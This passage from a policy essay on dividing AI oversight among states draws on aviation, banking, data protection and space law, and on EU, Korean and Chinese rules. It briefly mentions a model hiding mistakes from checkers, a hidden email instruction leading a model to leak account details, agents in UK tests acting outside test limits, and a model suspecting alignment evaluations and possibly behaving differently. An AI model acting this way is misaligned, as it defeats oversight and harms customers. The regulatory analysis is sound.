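The procedures for a failed link are worth copying too. Cutting off a remote pilot station mid-flight could cause the accident the government wanted to prevent. Switching off a data centre is usually less dangerous, but it could still leave Kenyan customers unable to use their bank. Or the American company might send their requests to a data centre in another country, where the model would have the same fault. Except in an emergency, Ireland should therefore warn the United States and the states of use before it orders a shutdown, and the United States should stop the company from restarting the faulty model elsewhere.

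## Dividing duties between the deployer's state and the states of use

In the running example, the United States approves the model and Ireland protects the computers that serve it, but neither has much reason to examine the banking software. That job falls to Brazil, the deployer's state, or to Kenya, the state of use. Brazil can summon the managers of the firm that makes the software, but Kenya may have nobody to summon because a company can serve Kenyans entirely over the internet.

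### Supervising a deployer like an airline

In aviation, the State of the Operator certifies the airline but does not approve the aircraft's design again. To get its operator certificate under Annex 6, the airline must show that it has a suitable organisation, a way of supervising flights, a training programme and maintenance arrangements that fit the flying it plans to do. The accompanying operations specifications list the aircraft types and regions the certificate covers.

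Brazil could supervise the software firm in much the same way. Its regulator would start from the American approval of the model and assess whether this firm can run this product safely. It would check whether the firm has tested the software in its customers' languages, whether staff can overrule the model, and what happens to customers if the model is unavailable. The authorisation could also list permitted uses. For example, it could allow the software to answer questions about account balances but not to decide on loans until the firm produces more evidence.

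An airliner changes only when somebody works on it, but the American company can replace the model overnight. Brazil's authorisation would then rest on tests of a model the software no longer uses. Brazil should therefore require the firm to get advance notice of updates from the developer and, ideally, the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one.

Brazil may also lack a motive to supervise the firm. An airline usually carries many of its own country's citizens, but the Brazilian firm might sell only to Kenyans, and Brazil would then pay for supervision that protects people abroad. China's *Interim Measures* already exclude services that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. A treaty would have to require the deployer's state to supervise exported products as strictly as domestic ones, which no current law seems to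 do.

Kenya's power depends on who provides the software to customers. If a Kenyan bank offers it to its customers, Kenya is a deployer's state too, and its central bank can order the bank to stop using it. If customers download the software directly from the Brazilian firm, Kenya is only a state of use. A small country can therefore gain some control by requiring certain services to reach the public through a business it licenses. Most countries already do this for banking and medicine, but it would be hard for a general chatbot.

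### Faults in the model and faults in the product

Brazil and Kenya need to know which problems are theirs. The division below is an inference from who can see and fix each fault.

| Fault | Where it arises | Who is best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can plan an attack on a power grid | Model | Developer's state |
| The model hides its mistakes from people checking its work | Model | Developer's state |
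| The software supplies last year's interest rates | Product | Deployer's state |
| The software lets the model move money without asking the customer | Product | Deployer's state |
| The model misunderstands questions about loans in Swahili | Both | State of use |
| A hidden instruction in an email makes the model reveal account details | Both | Developer's state and deployer's state |

One way to classify a fault is to imagine the same model in a different product, and then a different model in the same product. The model would still be able to attack a power grid if a travel agency, rather than a bank, used it. Any model given the old interest rates would produce misleading answers. The hidden instruction does damage only if the model follows it and the software has given the model access to both emails and accounts. For this fault, the American company should make the model less likely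 to follow such instructions, and the Brazilian firm should limit what the model can do if it follows one.

The two companies may well blame each other. When customers are being harmed, a treaty could require the deployer's state to act first, because the deployer can switch off a feature in minutes. The dispute over causes could be left for later.

European law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from models with equivalent impact. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that other firms build on them.

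### The choices open to a state of use

A state of use can rely on foreign regulators, check AI systems itself or limit which ones enter its market. The drawbacks of these options depend heavily on how much the developer wants customers in that state.

| Choice | Cost for a large market, such as the EU | Cost for a small market, such as Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the foreign approval | It gives up influence that it could have used, and inherits any fault the foreign regulator missed | Very little money, but it has no say, and problems specific to Kenya may go unnoticed |
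| Validate the approval after its own checks | It needs a large specialist staff, and its public may get products later | It has few qualified examiners, and the developer may ignore their questions |
| Require a local representative | Little, because most developers will pay for access | Some developers may leave rather than pay |
| Restrict certain uses | Some products arrive late or without some features | The developer may withdraw the whole product rather than make a Kenyan version |
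| Block the product | Businesses lose a tool, and the developer's state may retaliate | Kenyans lose the product and the developer barely notices |

Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with a national rule costs a developer $2 million a year. If the developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU, the cost is 0.02% of its revenue there. If it earns $1 million a year in Kenya, the cost is twice its revenue there and it would probably leave, so a rule that works in the EU can fail in Kenya.

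Recognising another regulator's approval is the obvious choice for Kenya, but the 737 MAX showed that regulators that rely on another's approval can miss the same fault. Kenya could reduce this risk by recognising the approval of the model while still checking the banking software. A few bank employees who speak Swahili and English could do much of the checking.

Blocking has produced mixed results even for a fairly large country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and an age check. In January 2025 the authority issued an order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italians could still use DeepSeek's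 models through other companies, because DeepSeek had published their weights.

Small states would have more influence over developers if they regulated together. The 27 EU countries share one set of rules and one office that enforces the rules on models, so a developer that leaves Malta's market has to leave Germany's as well. An East African or African Union scheme could work similarly, but its members would have to agree on when to refuse a model.

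### Whom the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act is the most detailed law by which states of use regulate foreign developers. Article 2 gives several connecting factors, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original text.

The Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments kept this rule. The Act therefore applies to the American company in the example if it sells access to the model in France.

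The EU AI Act also covers businesses in the EU that use AI systems in their work, and foreign companies whose system's output "is used in the Union". If a bank in Lisbon relied on a credit score that the Brazilian software produced in Nairobi, the Act could reach the Brazilian firm. The rule on output refers to systems but not models, so the credit score alone would not bring the American company under the Act.

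The EU AI Act does not list the location of the computers among its grounds for applying. If an American company ran its model in Ireland but served only Kenyans, it would probably owe nothing under the Act, because it would have supplied nothing to the EU market. A German firm that sold AI software only to Kenyan banks would probably also fall outside the rules for suppliers. The Act protects people in Europe, and a treaty would have to add any duty that Europe owed to people elsewhere.

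Treaty drafters should also be careful with the Act's terms, because a treaty that borrowed the word "deployer" without its definition could give the duty to the wrong state. The Act calls a business that develops a system and sells it under its own name a "provider", and a business that uses the system a "deployer". The Brazilian firm would therefore be the provider of the banking software, and a bank that used it would be the deployer.

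Whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally is an open question, according to Pistillo (2026), who finds arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. If an American developer used an unreleased model to write software that it then sold in Europe, one could argue that the model's output was used there. But the Act excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A model can stay internal for months, and Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

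### What the EU requires, and from when

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full risk management framework within five business days of confirming it. Signatories must also hold a model back if they find its risks unacceptable. Because they make that judgement themselves, the code is closer to California's SB 53 than to a type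 certificate.

The rules have come into effect in stages, and European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to evaluate models; the AI Office's exclusive powers over certain products |
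| 10 August 2026 | Detailed procedures for evaluations and fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The European Commission (2025) gave the two dates. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists the July 2026 date and the start of the AI Office's exclusive powers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an annotated copy of the Act, gives the start date of the evaluation power in *Article 92* and that of the procedures in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

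As a result, the EU can already act on a dangerous model but cannot yet enforce its high-risk rules against a credit-scoring product. The amendments cite delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. Kenya has far fewer officials and would probably find both tasks harder.

### The Commission's powers over a foreign developer

The Commission can evaluate a model when documents do not show whether the provider has complied, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

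The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let officials ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials may also make the company switch off logging that would show what they tested. This is much more than a Kenyan regulator could get as a customer, and on paper it is close to what the developer's own state could demand.

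After an evaluation, the European Commission may request changes to reduce a serious risk. *Article 93* also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Annex 8 does not require evidence of a breach before approval can be withheld from a dangerous design. Under the Act, a developer that had completed all its paperwork could argue that the Commission had no infringement to justify an emergency ban.

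EU officials cannot enter an office in California, so the Commission depends on a company there wanting to stay in the European market. The Commission's powers had applied for only four months by early December 2026, too short a time to show whether a large developer would hand over its weights.

The 2026 amendments also changed supervision inside the EU so that the AI Office supervises the product as well as the model when the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both. Exceptions cover areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and some products of financial institutions, and national authorities still supervise most businesses that only use AI. The change is sensible because a company that controls both the model and the product cannot easily refer the regulator's questions to another company.

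If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can still send the office a reasoned request to investigate. Within four months, the office must either say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. A treaty could give Kenya the same right to an answer from the United States about the model or from Brazil about the software. Four months would be far too slow if customers were losing money, so Kenya would also need its own power to suspend the software.

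### Making someone answer within the country

A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Article 54, reproduced in RGPD's *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, requires a written mandate, which the representative must show the AI Office on request. According to the Future of Life Institute, the representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and cooperate with the authorities. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the developer.

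A representative gives the regulator a local contact but little control over the model. A law firm in Brussels, for example, can receive letters and hand over documents, but it cannot retrain the model. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office. This gives the regulator a useful warning, but it also removes its local contact just as the dispute begins. A treaty could require the departing representative to keep the documents and accept official letters until the developer appoints a replacement.

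South Korea's *AI Basic Act*, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It requires foreign AI companies without a Korean address to appoint a domestic agent, but only if they exceed certain thresholds, such as an average of a million users a day in Korea. The agent's tasks include submitting the results of required safety measures. If the agent breaks the law in doing so, the foreign company counts as the offender.

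The Korean limits spare small companies a cost that might keep them out of the country, and a smaller market could reasonably copy that exemption. However, the limits could miss a dangerous model that had few Korean users. The penalty for not appointing an agent is also at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to collect such fines for at least the first year. A fine that small is unlikely to make a large developer comply, though concern for its reputation might.

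China acts more directly against foreign generative AI services that break its rules. Under Article 20 of its *Interim Measures*, the internet regulator must have other bodies take "technical measures" against them, which in practice can mean blocking them. The measures do not require foreign providers to appoint a representative. China can do this because it already filters its internet and has domestic models to offer instead. Kenya has neither, and a filter on that scale could be used for censorship far more easily than for AI safety.

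Each additional national rule raises the cost of serving the country that adopts it. Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that a single AI decision could break several laws at once, with separate penalties for each. A treaty could allow one representative to act for a developer in every participating state, provided each state could contact that person directly.

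### Testing by a state that did not develop the model

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closest to showing what testers outside the developer's state can do. British law does not require developers of the main American models to submit them to AISI, so the institute depends on voluntary access.

AISI began working on Anthropic's Mythos models in April 2026. Anthropic restricts these models to approved partners because they are unusually good at hacking. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

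*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a month later a newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first attack could partly be luck, but no model had solved the second simulation before. That second result shows why a regulator should test updated versions of a model it has already seen.

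AISI had more access than a normal customer. Out-Law reported that, in tests of Anthropic and OpenAI agents over the summer, AISI switched off some of the companies' cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It also deliberately gave the agents internet access, and some of them acted outside the test's limits. Neither arrangement means that AISI held the models' weights. The tests of Mythos 5 took place after its launch.

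In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first, although it gave the model to comparable American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models. Anthropic had not explained why. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist, but OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

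AISI had no power to demand the model or to delay or stop its release. It could publish a critical report afterwards or warn ministers.

The exclusion does not seem to have become permanent. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the institute described tests on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Even with access, a foreign tester may therefore get misleading results, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

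The developer's government can also cut off access. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related Anthropic model for general use, and foreign users lost access. The United States lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. TNW reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still did not have Mythos 5.1.

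These cases support a legal right to test before release. A treaty could name a few foreign institutes with suitable staff and security, and require the developer's state to get them access for, say, 30 days. The developer's state would have to put the institutes' findings in the approval file and answer any serious objection before it allowed the release, but the institutes would not need a veto. The treaty might have to start with close allies because of the worries about secrecy.

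Countries without their own testing institute could use another country's results. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation in June. Under a similar agreement, Kenya could receive a confidential summary of the results and add its own tests in Swahili.

### When the developer publishes the weights

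Most of these powers depend on some company still being able to change or withdraw the model. They largely stop working once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then host, alter and offer a copy that no state can recall.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. The Chinese company Moonshot released it on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. On 3 December, the model led all models with public weights on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

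Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%, as TNW (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Somebody else could also train the published model on the missing material.

Moonshot could make this change only because it still controlled the model. For a model like this, every duty that depends on a single controller has to be met before publication. The developer's state would need to be told of the plan to publish and to decide whether to allow it.

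Testing would also have to be tougher than for a model that stays on the company's computers. Testers should remove the safeguards, as AISI did, and then try to restore any ability the developer trained out or left out. If a small team can bring back the hacking skill in a week, the state should treat the model as having that skill. The security duty would matter until publication, since an early theft would give one attacker the model before anybody else had prepared for it.

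Moonshot released its model 12 days before it published the weights. A treaty could usefully require a similar delay, with developers offering a powerful model only as a service for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, before they publish the weights. Other states could test the model during that time, and the developer could still correct any faults they found. Developers would object to the delay, and competitors might use it to catch up. But these drawbacks are fairly small given that nobody can reverse the decision to publish.

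China does not appear to require such a delay, and the export controls it proposed in October would make licensing simpler for open-source exports.

Once a model's weights are published, states of use take on more of the oversight. If a Kenyan company ran Kimi on its own computers and offered it to customers, Kenya would become both a host state and a deployer's state. It could order the company to test its product, report faults and install a corrected version. It would also have to watch for foreign services that used the same weights under other names. Host states could shut down the largest of these services, but a criminal running a private copy would be much harder to find.

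European law only partly adapts to this. Developers of open-source models don't have to appoint an EU representative unless the models pose systemic risk, so Moonshot might need one if Kimi's training passed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presuming such risk. The Commission could ask Moonshot to withdraw the model, but Moonshot could remove only its own service and downloads.

A firm that modifies a published model takes on the provider's duties only if the change is large. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, a firm could use almost 10^26 FLOP on changes and stay below that threshold. Changes that take much less computation can remove safeguards, so a treaty should base these duties on what a modification does as well as how much computation it took.

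Publication also benefits a state of use. Kenyan researchers could examine every part of the model without asking the developer or the Chinese government, and a local firm could improve the model's Swahili. A foreign export ban would not stop them from using copies they already had. But nobody abroad could fix the model for all its users, so Kenya's own regulators would need the staff to find faults and make each local business correct them.

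## Choosing a lead state when several qualify or the developer moves

In the running example, the United States is clearly the developer's state because the company has its legal home, managers and engineers there. Suppose instead that a company was incorporated in Singapore, made its main decisions in San Francisco and employed half its engineers in London. Singapore, the United States and Britain could each claim to be the lead state, which decides for the others on a given duty, or each could leave the job to the other two.

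### Why overlap causes both repetition and gaps

Game theorists have a simple model of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group gains if at least one member does a costly job, but each would rather that somebody else did it. Suppose five governments would all benefit from a test of a dangerous model, the test costs one-fifth of what each would gain, and none knows what the others are doing. If all five reason alike, each will sometimes test and sometimes wait. The balance point comes when the chance that the other four all wait equals the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2. If q is the chance that any one government waits, then q⁴ = 0.2 and q is about 0.67. This gives:

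- Nobody tests the model: q⁵ ≈ 13%
- Exactly one government tests it: 5 × (1 − q) × q⁴ ≈ 33%
- Two or more test it: the remaining 53% or so

So the governments waste effort more than half the time, and about one time in eight nobody tests the model. With only two governments, nobody tests it one time in 25. Adding three capable regulators therefore makes a gap more likely. Real governments can ask one another what they are doing, so the exact figures don't matter much, but a regulator often can't tell how thorough another's check was.

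Naming a lead state solves this problem, but the lead may be slow, weak or too friendly to the company. Data protection, banking and space law each deal with that risk differently.

### The lead authority in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to AI companies that use personal data, for example to train a model. Each member state has its own data protection authority. *Article 56 Competence of the lead supervisory authority* (2016) gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where the company has its main or only establishment. Another authority may handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country.

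According to RPC's *EDPB adopts opinion on “main establishment” of a controller in the EU* (2024), a main establishment must decide how the company uses personal data and have the power to have those decisions carried out, so an address alone is not enough. The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together.

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the others, who have four weeks to object, with reasons. If the lead accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft and the others get two more weeks. If it rejects one, it must refer the dispute to the Board, whose decision is binding. According to the EDPB's *Article 65 FAQ* (2021), the Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to reach a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough, and the chair breaks a tie. The Board uses the same procedure when authorities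 disagree about which should lead.

Objections can change the result a lot. Ireland is the lead for many American technology companies. Its Data Protection Commission proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Other authorities objected, the Board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million.

The other authorities find it much harder to deal with a lead that takes too long. The GDPR requires the lead to submit its draft "without delay" but sets no deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) will add deadlines. A presumed lead will have six weeks from receiving a complaint to confirm that the case is its own or, if others disagree, send the question to the Board. It must then produce a draft decision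 within 15 months, and can extend this deadline once by up to 12 months in a complex case. If it misses the extended deadline, an authority that has warned of a need to act may take provisional measures in its own country.

These rules apply from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox (2025). The right to step in after a missed deadline is worth copying, but 27 months is too long for AI because the company might have replaced the model several times by then.

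### How OpenAI's case moved to Ireland

Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT in 2023 began a longer case, and OpenAI gained a European lead authority while Italy was still investigating. The dates below come from the judgment and from PPC Land.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, with no establishment in the EU |
| 20 March 2023 | A fault lets some users see the titles of other users' conversations |
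| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data |
| 26 January 2024 | Italy opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and becomes the lead |
| 2 November 2024 | Italy fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the fine |

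Italy's authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The authority also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 fault. It fined OpenAI and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

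The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, held that Italy could lawfully open its case against OpenAI in January 2024 but should have sent it to Ireland in February. The court relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), under which the lead authority can change until an authority reaches a final decision, and pending cases pass to the new lead. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

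Italy had argued that the opinion applied only to continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished. The court replied that the opinion "mainly" concerned continuing breaches, which did not exclude finished ones. It added that, under Italy's reading, judges would have to examine the breaches before they knew which authority was entitled to investigate them.

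*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, argues that the ruling may leave no regulator with power over OpenAI's conduct at the launch. Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which Ireland recognised only after that conduct. If Ireland has no power over the earlier conduct, removing Italy's power does not transfer it to another regulator. The commentary also points out that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel because it has no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of them by getting an establishment recognised shortly before the first fine.

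ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) takes the milder view that the file simply passes to Ireland, which will presumably deal with it. The EDPB's opinion partly supports this, since evidence the first authority gathered remains valid and the new lead can use it. But the opinion does not directly address a breach that ended before the new lead had any connection to the company. A treaty should cover that case explicitly.

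The court's cut-off date is at least easy to apply. The EDPB also had good reason to let the lead change, because the authority where the company now has an office is more likely to be able to enforce a decision. But this lets a company change its regulator after learning that it is under investigation. The EDPB tried to prevent this by requiring the company to prove that a move is real and lasting. The Rome court, however, treated OpenAI's subsidiary as its single establishment, relied on Ireland's recognition and did not examine what the staff in Dublin could decide. It did not find that OpenAI had set up the subsidiary to avoid Italian oversight.

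A lead authority can also get a good result for every country. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI on users' private messages. The Irish authority negotiated as their lead for the whole EU, so the other countries did not each have to persuade every company. The statement is the regulator's own account and does not name the companies, but 27 separate negotiations seem unlikely to have gone better.

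### BCCI and the bank supervisors

The GDPR at least requires its authorities to communicate with one another. Arrangements among bank supervisors were much looser when the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was growing. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972, and it eventually operated in about 70 countries.

A holding company in Luxembourg owned BCCI's two main banks. One was incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while the managers ran the group from London. Luxembourg supervised the bank incorporated there, though nearly all of its business was abroad. The Cayman authorities were responsible for the second bank, and the Bank of England for the branches in Britain. Nobody supervised the group as a whole, because Luxembourg law did not treat the holding company as a bank. Until 1987 the two banks also had different auditors.

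This made fraud much easier to hide. BCCI could move bad loans between the two banks, and each supervisor saw only its own part of the accounts. Luxembourg's regulator knew it couldn't oversee such a group and wanted Britain to take a larger role, but the Bank of England was reluctant. In 1987 several supervisors formed a "college" to share information, which helped somewhat but couldn't replace a single supervisor with the power to examine everything. Regulators closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, after its auditors reported fraud on a huge scale.

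A company could arrange an AI business in the same way, with its models held by a subsidiary in one country, its computers rented through a subsidiary in another, and its researchers in a third. Each regulator could check its own part properly and still not know how powerful the models were or who had copies of them.

In 1992 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, responded with four minimum standards:

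1. A home supervisor that is capable of the job should supervise every international bank and banking group as a whole.
2. A bank should get consent from both its home supervisor and the host supervisor before it opens an establishment abroad.
3. The home supervisor should have the right to gather information from the bank's foreign establishments.
4. A host supervisor that is not satisfied on these points may impose restrictions, including a refusal to let the bank open.

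The fourth standard makes the others effective because a country that supervises its banks badly may leave them unable to expand abroad. Banks therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator. National laws can make the standards binding even though the standards are not a treaty. The United States had already passed a law in 1991 that generally required foreign banks to show, before opening a branch, that their home country supervised the whole group.

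AI has no such rule yet, though Trager and colleagues' proposal to refuse imports from uncertified countries would work in much the same way. Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI developers than to banks, because a developer usually needs no local licence or office, and small states would have to refuse its models together for the refusal to matter.

A 1995 European Union directive later addressed this structure by requiring a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office. A group could therefore no longer run a Luxembourg bank from London. The same rule would work well for AI, because head office and registered office are two of the most likely tests for choosing a lead state, and they would then give the same answer.

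### Shared liability in space law

Space law puts less emphasis on finding a single responsible state. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching State" is a state that launches an object or procures its launch, or a state whose territory or facility is used for the launch. All the launching states are liable for damage the object causes. If it hits something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the victim's state does not have to prove fault.

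The victim's state can demand the full amount from any launching state. The state that pays can then recover shares from the others. The launching states may agree on those shares in advance, but this does not reduce the victim's rights.

Suppose an AI treaty copied this rule and the banking software caused $60 million of damage in Kenya. Kenya could claim all of it from the United States. If the states had agreed that the United States would bear 60%, Brazil 30% and Ireland 10%, the United States would then recover $18 million from Brazil and $6 million from Ireland. Kenya would not have to prove whether the fault was in the model or the product before it got any money.

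Small host countries could object that, after running only a few of the computers, they might face a claim for the whole loss and then have to pursue a much more powerful government for its share. They might reasonably refuse to join the treaty, or to host AI at all. Capping what a host pays when it has carried out its own duties would help, but Kenya would then need the right to claim the rest from the developer's state.

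There is also little experience to draw on. The best-known claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, in northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union was the only launching state, so the case did not show how several launching states would divide the compensation.

Liability arises after damage occurs, but a state must oversee the space object before then. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires the launching states to decide together which of them will register the object, and the state of registry has jurisdiction and control over it. Space law therefore also has a lead state, chosen by agreement. This works better for satellites than it would for AI, because the states usually know about a launch well in advance and a satellite can't be copied.

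### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Even without a treaty on AI, states may have some duty to prevent harm to one another. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm apply to the "state of origin", the state where a hazardous activity is planned or carried out. This state should require prior authorisation, assess the risk, and notify and consult states likely to be harmed. It must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm, but it need not guarantee that none will occur.

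The articles fit advanced AI well in some respects. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so a government could not ignore a model just because a catastrophe was unlikely. They also require authorisation before an activity starts.

The articles fit less well in other respects. They cover only harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences, so damage to a power grid might count, while purely financial losses in Kenya probably would not. A factory on a river has a few identifiable neighbours to notify, but a widely used model could harm people almost anywhere. The articles are also not a treaty. Parts of them reflect customary law, but how much of them does is disputed.

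The Commission's commentary gives priority to territory when several states have jurisdiction over the same activity. For a model trained in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, this would give duties to both the United States and the United Arab Emirates but would not determine which should lead. It would also favour a host state over the state where the company's engineers work, although the host may know little about the model. Territory therefore justifies giving every host state some duties, but it is a poor basis for deciding which state approves the model.

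The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyberattacks, concludes that a state must act when it knows that someone is using computers on its territory to cause serious harm abroad. Most of its experts did not accept a general duty to prevent such attacks by monitoring those computers. Applied to AI, the majority's view supports the narrow reading of *Corfu Channel*, under which a state need not search for dangerous models.

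### When the company changes country

Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports, shows that a developer's move can do little to settle which state should lead oversight. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

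China began investigating almost immediately and blocked the deal in the spring of 2026 on national security grounds. Meta had insisted that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), but it started to undo the deal. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

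In August Manus announced that it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the original founders were back in charge by early September. Some users lost the data they had created since the sale, after getting only 12 days to make copies.

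The company was Singaporean on paper and had an American owner, but it still had to follow an order from China. Its founders and earlier work in China presumably gave Beijing much of its leverage. The dispute was about who could own the technology, not whether it was safe, so it isn't an example of AI oversight. But it suggests that the old state will often keep real power over a company that has moved. A treaty can build on that power, for instance by requiring the old state to finish a safety investigation, but it should not give that state a general right to stop companies from leaving.

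In aviation, the approval of a design can pass from one State of Design to another when a different company takes over the design. EASA's *FAQ n.19477* gives several examples: approval of the Bell 206 helicopter passed from the United States to Canada, that of the British Aerospace 125 business jet from Britain to the United States, and that of the small R 2000 aeroplane from France to New Zealand.

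Responsibility for issuing the Bell 206's safety orders passed from the FAA to Canada on 14 September 1995. Operators must follow the FAA's orders from before that date and Canada's from after it. EASA also publishes a list of the old American orders that are still valid. The move therefore did not cancel any of the earlier orders, and operators can tell which government issued each one.

American law requires the holder to notify the FAA before transferring the certificate. The holder can transfer it to a company under another State of Design only if the United States has an agreement with that state on accepting the product.

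A model can move much faster than a helicopter programme. A company could send the weights to Singapore in an afternoon, leave the engineers in San Francisco and announce that Singapore was now responsible for oversight. Under a treaty, the lead state should stay the same until the people who control the model have moved too.

### A rule for choosing the lead

The rule below is an inference from these cases, and no treaty contains it. It concerns who approves the model and who can order corrections to it. Host states and deployers' states would keep their own duties.

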